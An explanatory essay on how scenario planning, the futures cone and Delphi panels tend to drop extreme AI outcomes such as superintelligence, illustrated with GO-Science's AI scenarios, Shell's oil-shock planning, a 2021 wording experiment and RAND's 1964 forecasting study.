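# How leaving extreme outcomes out of foresight exercises affects AI risk assessment

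## What does it mean to leave extreme outcomes out of a foresight exercise?

In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises the British prime minister and cabinet on science, wrote five scenarios for how artificial intelligence might develop by 2030. It left superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, out of all five. The published version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), lists superintelligence separately among its "wildcards", radical outcomes that the office considered possible but not likely by 2030 and that policymakers could use as shocks to test their plans.

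Bracketing out an outcome means leaving it out of the main analysis, whether or not anyone calls it impossible. Studies of the future routinely do this, often because no workshop can discuss everything. Extreme outcomes, or tail outcomes, are the most likely to be left out. They lie far from what people expect, in either direction, and experts usually judge them improbable. The choice matters more than usual with AI because some of these outcomes would change society as much as the industrial revolution did (the usual meaning of "transformative AI") or end in human extinction.

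### Foresight, forecasts and risk assessment

A foresight exercise is a structured study of possible futures, done to inform decisions. It may be a scenario workshop, a search for early signs of change, or a Delphi panel, in which experts answer a questionnaire in several rounds. In a guide for Australian officials, APS Reform (2024) describes such work as systematically exploring probable, possible and preferable developments, using multiple plausible scenarios.

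A scenario is a coherent story of one possible future, usually without a probability. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) uses a definition of scenarios as possible and plausible narratives that come in sets. By that definition, an implausible story is not a scenario, so somebody has to decide what counts as plausible before a story can join the set.

A forecast puts a probability on an outcome. In Taylor's *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (1993), a planning text for the US Army, "it will rain tomorrow" is a prediction, while "there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow" is a forecast. *The Futures Toolkit* (GO-Science, 2024), the British manual of foresight methods, uses the word more narrowly, for models that project past trends forward. Such models rest on a fixed view of how the whole system works, and they become less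 reliable over longer periods as the world changes. Foresight methods are for cases where the system itself may change.

Risk assessment needs an account of what could go wrong and an estimate of how likely and how bad it would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on evaluating risks from the most advanced AI models, divides the job accordingly. People formulate plausible catastrophic events, then assign losses and probabilities to them, and repeat the cycle. In the simplest calculation the expected loss is a sum over the outcomes on the list:

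expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Expected loss is the sum of each listed outcome's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Leaving an outcome off the list therefore gives the same total as if someone had studied it and judged its probability to be zero.

Armed forces and large companies were among the first customers for scenarios. Gall and colleagues trace scenarios to the American military think tank RAND and planners at the oil company Shell, whose approach became the Intuitive Logics school. Taylor wrote his scenarios for an army study of where to station its forces in 2020, and the Air National Guard later used a revised set for its long-range plan. Civilian governments now buy a lot of this work too. GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* points British officials to a procurement framework with 35 suppliers, and lists supporting investment decisions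 as one use of futures work.

Government departments have used GO-Science's 2023 AI scenarios to stress-test policies by asking how a policy would fare in each future, according to the updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). GO-Science wants the new set to serve as a shared baseline for long-term planning. Any outcomes missing from that baseline would then be missing from the starting point of every department that uses it.

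### The futures cone

Foresight practitioners often sort futures with a diagram called the futures cone. Its tip is the present, and it widens with time because the range of possible futures grows. In most versions, the more probable futures sit near the middle and the less plausible ones towards the edge.

In 1978, Norman Henchey divided futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferable. According to Gall and colleagues, a group in the US Department of Defense most likely drew the first "cone of plausibility" in late 1986. Taylor published it in 1990. In 1994, Trevor Hancock and his co-author Bezold drew Henchey's four classes as a cone in an article on the future of health. The Australian foresight scholar Joseph Voros began adapting their version in 2000.

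Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, defines each class of future by a verb. A possible future *might* happen, perhaps using knowledge that nobody has yet, as with the warp drive. A plausible future *could* happen, given what people now understand about physics and society. A probable future is *likely to* happen, usually because current trends point that way. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. A preferable future is one that somebody thinks *ought to* happen, and it can lie anywhere in the cone. Hancock (2019), in *We face alternative health futures*, places Star Trek's transporter beam, limitless free energy and instant cures for cancer in the implausible zone.

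For extreme outcomes, the most important boundary is between plausible and implausible futures, which people draw at a particular date with what they know then. Voros treats all the classes of futures as subjective judgements made in the present, and notes that the Apollo 11 landing passed through most of them, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. AI provides a faster example. GO-Science kept superintelligence out of its main set of scenarios, but three years later, one of the five main scenarios in its update, "Take-Off", has AI outperforming expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030.

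The cone is a diagram rather than a method, and its users disagree about what it shows. Gall and colleagues compared 14 versions on 11 features and found that they differed on nine. Critics have objected to the cone's rigid categories and to its outer boundary, which excludes whatever seems ridiculous.

Taylor and Voros also define wildcards differently. Taylor places them outside the cone of plausibility by definition, because they look implausible today, although he warned that one can become "quite real at any time". Voros allows the term for any future outside the probable zone, so a wildcard can be plausible.

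GO-Science's usage falls between these. It counted a scenario as plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt that it could happen. It said it made superintelligence a wildcard because it was not likely by 2030, though it added that there was dispute over whether superintelligence was possible at all. On Voros's definitions, an outcome that is "not likely" is outside the probable but may or may not be plausible. GO-Science seems to have set superintelligence apart because it was unlikely, even though the study's own test for scenarios was plausibility.

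### Four ways an outcome drops out

A foresight exercise can leave out an outcome that nobody has rejected, because nobody brings it up. *Dark Speculation* treats this as the central difficulty with advanced AI, because many potential harms have neither occurred nor "been meaningfully imagined", so nobody can list every event that needs a probability. For example, a workshop of bankers on AI fraud may never discuss AI systems that act outside anyone's control.

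People leave out extreme outcomes partly through reluctance, not only through ignorance. Hancock observes that people do not like to explore a future of decline or collapse, yet if asked they find it plausible, even quite likely. The way workshops are run may make this worse. In its toolkit, GO-Science urges participants to consider some extreme outcomes, but it also warns against "overly utopian or dystopian" perspectives and suggests that facilitators ask about the upside or downside when a discussion moves towards either extreme. A cautious facilitator will find it easier to follow that warning than to press participants to consider extreme outcomes.

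Other outcomes are considered but then rejected as implausible. In the 2023 British study, GO-Science chose five critical uncertainties, which are factors both important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It gave each of them two "plausible but extreme" end states for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then compared every end state with every other and removed combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Any pair of end states from two different uncertainties occurs in eight of the 32 combinations, so deciding that two end states cannot coexist removes a quarter of the combinations. Experts then voted to help choose five of the 13 that were diverse and interesting enough, which excluded eight combinations that had passed the plausibility test.

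The choice of end states had already excluded some outcomes, though less visibly. The capability scale stopped at "initial AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence (AI at human level or above on most cognitive tasks) that could improve itself and set its own goals, so the comparison left out anything far beyond that. Taylor made the same choice more openly. His sets of scenarios contain no best case, worst case, upper limit or lower limit, and his guidelines for scenario writers include an optional rule to exclude disruptive and catastrophic events.

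When a study collects numerical estimates, reporting only an average can hide extreme answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents a 2023 survey in which 655 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because some respondents gave far higher figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that a version of the question with no time limit produced the same median and a mean of 16.2%. A minister who sees only the median or only the mean would not know how widely the answers varied.

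Foresight teams can also keep an outcome in the document but leave it out of the analysis, by moving it to an annex or a list of shocks. In 2023, GO-Science put superintelligence on a wildcard list, separate from its five scenarios. It wrote that the impact could be so significant that policymakers might find it worth considering, but a department could test its policy against all five scenarios without opening the list. How officials classify a risk can have a similar effect. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the British risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, which leaves the UK only one available route for preparing for an acute AI crisis.

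Some of these omissions are easier to catch than others. Readers can check a wildcard list or ask for the spread of estimates behind a median, but they have no record to check if nobody mentioned an outcome.

### What "bias" can mean

Whether leaving out extreme outcomes is a bias depends on what the exercise produces. A forecast is biased against such outcomes if the probabilities it gives them are systematically too low. Suppose a panel gives a 2% chance to each of 500 unlikely events, and 40 of them occur. If the panel were well calibrated, about ten would have occurred, so it underrates such events. A single surprise is much weaker evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is no set of past cases to count.

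Scenarios without probabilities cannot be wrong in this way. GO-Science excluded estimates of likelihood from its 2026 scenarios, and Taylor wrote that he intended none of his four as the most or least likely future. But leaving out an extreme outcome can still distort what readers later believe or prepare for. They may assume that nothing more extreme than the scenarios is possible, and spend nothing on preparing for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against basing plans on comfortable, seemingly probable futures, and argues that an event such as a 9/11-style attack needs comprehensive planning even if people think it unlikely.

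Showing that a distortion has happened requires evidence about the readers, not just the scenarios. That evidence could be their estimates before and after reading, or their plans and budgets. Including extreme outcomes might also distort readers' judgment, if a vivid story of machines taking over makes that outcome seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

Scenario writers often say that their scenarios are not predictions. This answers the criticism that they forecast badly, but not the criticism that they mislead readers. It also doesn't cover the wildcard label, because "not likely" is a probability in words and can be judged as a forecast. Taylor printed a table to help his readers interpret such phrases.

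### High extremes, low extremes and catastrophe

Extreme outcomes for AI include a stall in progress as well as the more obvious one, superintelligence. GO-Science's 2023 scenarios include one for slow progress, "AI Disappoints", with a capability score of 1 out of 5, and the 2026 scenarios range from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) include capability plateaus among the paths they explore in *Advanced AI*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

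The GO-Science scenarios also leave out an outright halt in AI progress. Even in "AI Disappoints" the systems improve somewhat, because GO-Science treated continued improvement in the most advanced models as one of the more certain trends behind all five futures. The study therefore left out an extreme at each end, but only the upper one is on its list of shocks, where neither of the two capability wildcards is a halt. So far, leaving out a halt has held up well. GO-Science's update cites an estimate by the research group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

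GO-Science also left very good futures out of its 2023 scenarios, in this case deliberately. None of the scenarios was largely benign, because GO-Science wanted to test policies against difficult conditions and assumed no new government action.

How capable AI becomes and how badly things go are separate questions. In the 2023 scores, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both have 5 for capability, but the first has 1 for safety and the second has 4. Catastrophe may not need extreme capability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that increasingly capable AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. GO-Science's 2026 update lists sources of significant harm that don't require dramatic gains in capability: cyberattacks, the misuse of AI's scientific abilities, systems outside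 human control and human dependence on AI. A study may therefore omit superintelligence and still cover catastrophe, or include superintelligence but look only at its effects on growth and jobs.

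## How do Shell-style scenarios decide what is too extreme?

Intuitive Logics, the scenario method that grew out of Shell's planning group, began as a way to make managers take an unwelcome future seriously. In the form most teams use today, participants exclude whatever they find implausible. In an experiment published in 2025, people asked for "plausible" outcomes gave much the same answers as people asked for "probable" ones, which suggests that participants exclude more than the method's supporters intend.

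### From nuclear war to the oil shock

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios of nuclear war to get officials to think through an event that many of them preferred not to discuss. He called this "thinking about the unthinkable". According to *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), planners at Shell's French company knew his approach and wondered whether it would suit a business. Pierre Wack was an economist at the French company and directed the Shell group's study of its business environment from 1971 to 1981.

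The French planners' first trial asked whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. Combining two answers to each question gave a two-by-two grid of four scenarios. Wack thought little of these scenarios because combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious, conflicting strategies and didn't help managers choose between them. He called such scenarios "first-generation" and considered them useful mainly for finding better questions.

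Wack's team learned more by asking what the oil-producing countries wanted. The team looked at how much oil each country had and how much extra income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both ample reserves and a pressing need for the money. The team concluded that producers would pump less than importers were counting on.

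In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the B family, the world found enough oil, as most people at Shell assumed it would. The planners wrote the B family to show managers how implausible that assumption was. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles": very large finds in every oil region at once, producing countries willing to run down their reserves for money they could not use, and no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand, since there would be no spare capacity to cope with one.

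By 1973 the planners regarded the disruption as certain and dropped the B family. They told the exploration managers that "the unthinkable was going to happen" and that they would lose most of their concessions. The oil embargo began that autumn.

Wack was describing his own work more than a decade later, but he acknowledged its failures. The disruption came two years earlier than in the A family of scenarios. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios, and the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. According to a 2013 Harvard Business Review article, the planners had envisioned the upheavals of the 1970s only "to some extent".

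Shell's planners excluded many outcomes too. Wack thought only two developments could delay the shock. Either another Middle East's worth of oil would be discovered in a country able to use the revenue, or customers would seize the producing countries. He ruled out both, but he based each exclusion on an argument about what the producers owned and needed. He also kept two scenarios he thought were illusions, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that never came.

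Even at Shell, what managers would accept limited how extreme the scenarios could be. In Wack's experience, a "surprise-free" scenario rarely came true, but he considered it essential to include one because managers who recognised none of the futures would find the whole exercise threatening and reject it.

### Eight stages and an AI example

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version of Intuitive Logics, which has eight stages. Suppose a government team uses it to study AI and public safety.

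1. The team sets a focal issue: how AI will affect public safety by 2035.
2. It lists driving forces that bear on the issue, such as the supply of chips, spending on research, leaks of AI models and safety testing.
3. It links these forces into clusters, which are diagrams of cause and effect. Each cluster leads to one "resolved outcome". Here there are three: how capable AI becomes, how many people can use the strongest systems, and how well operators control them.
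4. For each cluster, the team names "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes that could occur by 2035.
5. It ranks the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they would affect the focal issue, then keeps the top two.
6. It crosses the two remaining clusters to make a two-by-two grid.
7. It adds a few descriptive details to each quarter of the grid.
8. It writes up each quarter as a story.

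Teams mostly drop extreme outcomes at stages 4 and 5. At stage 4, somebody proposes superintelligence as the upper end of the capability cluster. Half the participants find that implausible, so the team settles on AI that can do most office work unaided. For the control cluster, somebody proposes AI systems that permanently escape human control, and the team settles on serious accidents that operators stop within days.

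At stage 5 the team ranks the clusters using those trimmed outcomes. Accidents that last a few days would not affect public safety very much by 2035, so the control cluster gets a low score for impact. It gets a low score for uncertainty too if most people in the room feel confident that operators will stay in charge. The team therefore keeps capability and access, which produces a grid like this:

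| | Few people can use the strongest AI | Almost anyone can use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most office work unaided | Rival states use AI to spy on each other | Criminals run automated attacks on hospitals and banks |
| AI improves only a little | Well-funded gangs commit more convincing fraud | Cheap scams multiply, but police mostly keep up |

None of the four stories includes AI outside human control, although nobody decided to exclude it from the study. The team made one judgement about plausibility and another about priorities, and each would have seemed reasonable to someone reading the minutes.

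The ranking at stage 5 is particularly weak on extreme outcomes, because a team that feels sure something won't happen will rate it low in uncertainty, however bad it would be. Disasters that most experts consider very unlikely usually get this rating. A high impact score could make up for it, but only if the disaster wasn't dropped at stage 4.

Limiting the grid to two clusters also leaves out combinations. Three clusters with two outcomes each make eight combinations, but the grid has room for only four. One of the eight is very capable AI that anyone can use and nobody controls well. It is probably the most dangerous combination, but it doesn't get its own story. The writers can bring control back as a detail in stages 7 and 8, though the method does not require them to.

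Teams vary the procedure, and the wording of stage 4 comes from one textbook, by Cairns and Wright. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that every version of Intuitive Logics relies on plausibility, even if the instructions don't use the word. The final grid closely resembles the French trial that Wack found unhelpful. Stages 2 and 3 are supposed to supply the analysis that the trial lacked, but a few days' workshop will rarely match a year or more of work on the motives of oil producers.

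### An experiment on the word "plausible"

What counts as too extreme depends largely on how people respond when a facilitator asks them for a plausible extreme. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in September 2021 with 264 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were native English speakers with a degree or equivalent qualification. After brief training, they studied cause-and-effect diagrams about Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK. They also saw the current figures, which were 2,989 deaths in August 2021 and a median house price of £264,244. They then gave one high and one low value each for deaths in February 2022 and house prices in August 2022.

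In a 3 × 2 experiment, the researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" values. Each person saw a simple diagram for one subject and a complex diagram for the other. The table gives the average gap between the high and low values, with standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied, in brackets.

| Prompt | Diagram | Covid deaths | House prices |
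|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Simple | 39,935 (124,269) | £174,251 (£133,200) |
| Surprising | Complex | 10,120 (20,067) | £212,619 (£207,032) |
| Plausible | Simple | 4,032 (4,116) | £100,123 (£93,898) |
| Plausible | Complex | 10,739 (21,118) | £82,857 (£70,177) |
| Probable | Simple | 5,123 (9,052) | £66,413 (£51,816) |
| Probable | Complex | 5,172 (4,936) | £85,378 (£82,523) |

The house-price results are the clearer of the two. Averaged over both diagrams, the range was about £193,000 for "surprising", £91,000 for "plausible" and £76,000 for "probable". The average high price was roughly 46% above the current one in the "surprising" group, against 19% for "plausible" and 16% for "probable". (The paper labels these figures as distances from the current price, but its ranges only add up if they are the estimates themselves.)

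Cohen's d expresses such differences as the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For house prices, d was 0.66 between "surprising" and "plausible" and 0.85 between "surprising" and "probable". For Covid deaths, the same two comparisons gave 0.29 and 0.33. After allowing for the other factors, the choice of word explained about 14% of the variation in the house-price ranges and 3% in the Covid ranges. The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference to either set of ranges.

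In one comparison, for house prices, "plausible" did widen the range over "probable" (d = 0.27, p = 0.039). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the wording had no effect. The paper's abstract omits this result and reports no significant difference between the two words. For Covid deaths, the average range was also wider for "plausible", but chance could easily explain the difference.

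Even the positive result depends on the choice of test. The p-values match one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.08 for the house-price result and about 0.06, instead of 0.03, for the Covid difference between "surprising" and "plausible". Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the Covid question, people who saw the simple diagram and the word "surprising" gave an average range of almost 40,000 deaths, with a standard deviation three times as large. A few enormous guesses probably account for most of that average. Among those who saw the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one. So the claim that "surprising" stretches people's thinking rests mainly on the house price answers, where it held for both diagrams.

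The participants were also unlike the people who usually build scenarios. They worked alone online for about 20 minutes, while a real exercise puts experts in a room together for several days. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this but say a realistic test would need several hundred knowledgeable people in matched teams. The experiment can't settle whether experts might give wider ranges because they know more ways for things to go wrong, or narrower ones because they trust what they already know.

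The prompt was also milder than the one in stage 4. The researchers asked for "a plausible high value", whereas the textbook asks for the most extreme outcome that is still plausible, so real workshops may get wider ranges out of the word "plausible" than this experiment did. Wider ranges are not necessarily better, and the researchers measured how far apart the answers were without reporting whether the "surprising" ranges were more useful or more likely to contain the figures that came later.

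### The case for plausibility

Supporters of the method prefer plausibility to probability because, they argue, estimating probabilities ties people to past events and present knowledge, both of which may understate how extreme the future could be. Derbyshire and colleagues cite Ramírez and Selin (2014) among those who take this view. They also cite Urueña (2019), who argues that "the plausible" includes "the probable", so people who look for plausible futures should consider a wider range of them. The futures cone also shows probable futures as a subset of plausible ones.

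Derbyshire used to hold this view. In an earlier paper, *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, he drew on the economist G. L. S. Shackle to support the use of plausibility and scenario planning's focus on extreme outcomes.

A team that gives an unprecedented event a 1% chance may well stop discussing it. If the team only has to explain how the event could happen, it can keep discussing it and perhaps learn something, even when nobody can justify a probability.

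If the plausible includes the probable, as supporters argue, people asked for plausible values should give clearly wider ranges than people asked for probable ones. In the experiment, the plausible range for house prices was about 20% wider, and the difference for Covid was not significant. The supporters' logic may be sound, but it had little effect on the numbers people wrote down.

Derbyshire and colleagues slightly overstate their conclusion that people treat the two words as near-synonyms. In a questionnaire at the end of their experiment, participants rated how well 11 statements described the word they had been given. The "plausible" group distinguished statements about likelihood, such as "likely to happen", from statements about a compelling story with nothing to block it, while the "surprising" group did not. So at least some people understood that a plausible event need not be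 likely, but they still chose similar values.

One explanation is that people use the past to judge whether a story is plausible, as well as how likely an event is. Derbyshire and colleagues cite Walton, O'Kane and Ruwhiu (2019), who found that participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". That is a poor test for advanced AI. No system more capable than any human has ever existed, so the fact that nobody has lost control of one is very little evidence about whether it could happen in the next ten years.

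The experiment does not address another reason to make scenarios plausible, which at Shell was to get executives to listen. According to Harvard Business Review, the company brought Wack in to win the attention of its most senior executives, and he concentrated on plausible stories about Shell's business environment. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) likewise describes scenarios as "coherent and credible" stories. A scenario that its readers dismiss will not change their plans, so a team has a good reason to care about credibility even if the word "plausible" does not make the team more imaginative.

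A team can make an extreme outcome credible by working out how it could happen. The managers who saw Wack's scenarios didn't find an oil shock plausible at first, but his team showed them which countries would hold back oil and why. A group that has to write down the causal steps to an outcome before rejecting it will at least examine the outcome. Without that requirement, the group can reject an outcome because it sounds wrong, which makes plausibility a test of familiarity.

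Derbyshire and colleagues propose a simpler change, asking for "surprising" values at stage 4. This would probably widen the range, but surprise depends on what people already expect. A long plateau would surprise AI researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years, while superintelligence that soon would surprise many officials. A team would still need a good mix of people, or a clear idea of what its members expect, to know which extremes the new wording would bring in.

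House prices and deaths also have an obvious scale, on which a more extreme outcome is a higher or lower number. Asking for a surprising number of AI accidents might raise the figure a team considers from ten a year to a thousand. It would not necessarily make anyone think of an AI system that operators cannot switch off, which is a different kind of event. Other methods try to find such events directly, for example by starting from a disaster and working backwards.

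### AI in Shell's own scenarios

Shell still publishes scenarios, and AI is now central to them. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) contains three. In "Surge", AI sets off a new wave of economic growth. In "Archipelagos", worries about borders, trade and resources slow technology down. "Horizon" describes what it would take to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

In Surge, people welcome AI and do not challenge it much, according to a Shell (2025) blog post on the scenarios. A slide presentation by Wood (2025), also titled *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, describes the economic effects. AI displaces some work but raises output per worker enough to increase gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, overall. Inequality between countries widens initially, with the United States gaining most. In the 2030s, quantum computing makes AI more powerful and leads to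 what the slides call a "technocratic era".

In Shell's Surge scenario, the world economy is about 15% larger by 2060 than in the other two scenarios, according to Nieboer in *Surge of Optimism in Shell's Scenario*. Spread evenly over 35 years, that is roughly 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would make many people better off but is much less than a second industrial revolution would bring.

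Shell was bolder about energy than about AI. In its Surge scenario, factories make small nuclear reactors and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and every ocean-going ship runs on nuclear power by late in the century. Over the same 75 years, AI remains a technology that raises productivity and uses a lot of electricity.

Shell's summary, slides and blog post do not describe superintelligence, people losing control of AI, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, explosive growth, or a crash in AI investment that leaves new power stations without customers. The Archipelagos scenario covers part of the lower end of the range because technology develops more slowly in it, but international tension causes the slowdown, not a limit on what AI can do.

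Some of these omissions are easy to defend, because Shell's scenarios focus on energy and an oil company can't do much with a scenario that kills its customers. But that doesn't justify leaving out the attack on the grid or the investment crash, which would matter a great deal to an energy company. The web page for Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) mentions serious cyber incidents only in the legal notice, in a list of risks to the company's results. The 2026 edition keeps the same three scenarios and still presents AI mainly as a source of growth, innovation and demand for electricity.

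What counts as plausible may also depend on who writes the scenarios. Böhme (2025), in *Energy scenarios in the age of AI*, argues that scenarios from a company of Shell's size inevitably reflect its own preferences about what is plausible and worth investing in. He notes that Surge allows for a longer role for gas. A future in which AI drives growth and raises energy demand is convenient for Shell to explore. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to check whether Shell gave the same attention to futures that would be worse for its business.

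Shell writes in its disclaimer that its scenarios should stretch managers to consider events that may be "only remotely possible", but also that Surge and Archipelagos explore "a plausible range". It doesn't hold Horizon to that standard. Shell built Horizon backwards from a climate target, using assumptions that it considers technically possible but "not necessarily plausible". Shell therefore set aside the plausibility test to study a particular end point that many people want, and it could do the same to study an AI disaster.

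Shell also drew a forecast from its range of plausible scenarios, despite warning readers that scenarios are not predictions. Warming by 2100 was 2°C in the Surge scenario and about 2.2°C in Archipelagos, and Shell inferred from these figures in its blog post that warming was unlikely to exceed 2–2.5°C. Two scenarios chosen for their plausibility cannot support a claim about likelihood, because nobody had estimated the chance of outcomes outside them. A year later, Shell revised Archipelagos to reflect slower growth and greater geopolitical tension, and the scenario's warming by 2100 rose to 2.5°C, the top of that range.

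## What happens to outlying answers in a Delphi panel?

A Delphi panel estimates how likely outcomes are, which scenario writers usually don't do. Each expert answers alone, sees a summary of the group's answers and may then revise. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can give it a probability without first persuading the other experts that it is plausible. But the organisers choose which questions to ask again and which summary to publish, and either choice can leave out extreme answers.

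### Four rounds at RAND

Gordon and Helmer used Delphi to forecast up to 50 years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer kept the panellists from meeting to protect them from skilled speakers, prominent authorities and open confrontation with a majority.

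Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. For the science panel, they worked like this:

1. Panellists listed inventions and discoveries that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. Their answers produced 49 items.
2. For each item, panellists divided 100 percentage points among a series of future periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year in which each person's probability reached 50%. They then found the median year and the quartiles, which cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers and leave the middle half between them.
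3. Gordon and Helmer announced a consensus on ten items and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They chose 17 of the other 39 to ask about again, and requested reasons from people whose dates were unusually early or late.
4. Panellists saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons, and answered once more.

The panel's median date for widespread use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. Before the last round, the panel read a minority's argument that it would take 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and society would resist. The published chart shows only the median and the middle half of the final answers. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the question, and some panellists had dropped out or joined, so they could only guess why the dates moved.

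The calculation in round two had already left out some extreme views. A panellist might give an invention a 20% chance within ten years, but the summary used only the date at which that person's probability reached 50%, perhaps decades later. In later rounds, three panels also gave the dates at which their probability reached 90%, which were typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% dates. Nobody asked them for a 10% date, which would have been more useful to a planner worried about an invention arriving early.

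### Machine intelligence in 1964

The automation panel's second questionnaire included a question about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. About a quarter or more of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer thought the wording was ambiguous, so they replaced the question with one about when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. For the last round, they added that "comprehend" only meant answering questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median answer was 1995 with the new wording and 1990 after the clarification, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000.

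Gordon and Helmer used this item to show how better wording could help a panel agree. The new question was clearer but was about a much smaller event. A machine could pass an IQ test without becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, so the panel never resolved its original disagreement.

The science panel considered a similar item about machine intelligence and agreed that it would not happen for decades, if ever. This was one of the ten items on which Gordon and Helmer announced an early consensus. The other nine, including the use of telepathy, appear in their final chart of scientific breakthroughs, but this one does not.

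Computers could not score 150 on a standard IQ test by 2000, so even the latest date in the middle half of the automation panel's answers was too early. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short review for RAND, counts automatic translation, grammar assistants and jobs lost to robots among the study's successes. That count is mostly based on whether things happened, not when, and the predicted dates were often inaccurate. For example, the panels' combined forecasts included a permanent moon base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000.

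The population panel's median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion. The middle half of the panel's forecasts all fell below that, so a panellist who extrapolated the trend would have been an outlier, but closer to the actual figure than the median was.

### Dropped items and the "far-out predictor"

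Gordon and Helmer removed many items before the final round. They dropped 26 of the 58 developments suggested by the weapons panel because a majority considered them ineffective, unlikely to be feasible in the foreseeable future, or both. They dropped 22 of the science panel's items because the panel had not agreed about them and the researchers did not think them worth another round. An unusual idea could therefore be removed because most panelists rejected it or because they disagreed about it too much.

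These removals also make the panels look more united than they were. On questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. They acknowledged that they had not pursued some questions with widely divergent answers, and could not say whether opinions on those would have converged.

Medians caused a different problem on the war prevention panel. Its members estimated the chance of a major war within ten years, then estimated it again assuming that governments vigorously pursued the measures the members favoured. The median probability fell by 75%. But when Gordon and Helmer calculated the reduction for each person separately, the median reduction was only 25%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the person who gave the median answer the first time need not have given it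 the second time.

One objection to the study was that reporting medians and quartiles is unfair to the "far-out predictor", who may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi should reject an extreme opinion only if its supporter fails to justify it to the panel. They admitted they had not followed this principle closely enough. They should have pressed harder for minority reasons and let the panel criticise them, even if that took another round. They might then have kept some of the items they rejected early.

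### Ten experts and one catastrophe

The choice of summary matters most when experts disagree by factors of a hundred or more, as they do about AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts have not reached consensus on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI.

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by a fixed date. Five say 0.1%, two say 1%, and the other three say 5%, 20% and 40%. An organiser could report the median, the mean or the geometric mean of the odds. To get the last, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. The table also shows what would happen if one expert gave a different answer.

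| Summary | Original answers | If the 40% were 90% | If one 0.1% were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Mean | 6.75% | 11.75% | 6.74% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Middle half | 0.1% to 5% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.1% to 5% |

The median is useful when some answers may be mistakes or attempts to sway the result, because one extreme answer barely affects it. Medians also beat individual forecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks. In this example, though, the median falls in a gap between 0.1% and 1%, and no expert gave a figure near it. If one of the five lowest answers rose to 1%, the median would nearly double.

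The mean is over 12 times the median. It is the right figure, including for calculating expected loss, for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct probability. But two people's answers account for almost 90% of the mean, so it will be badly wrong if they are.

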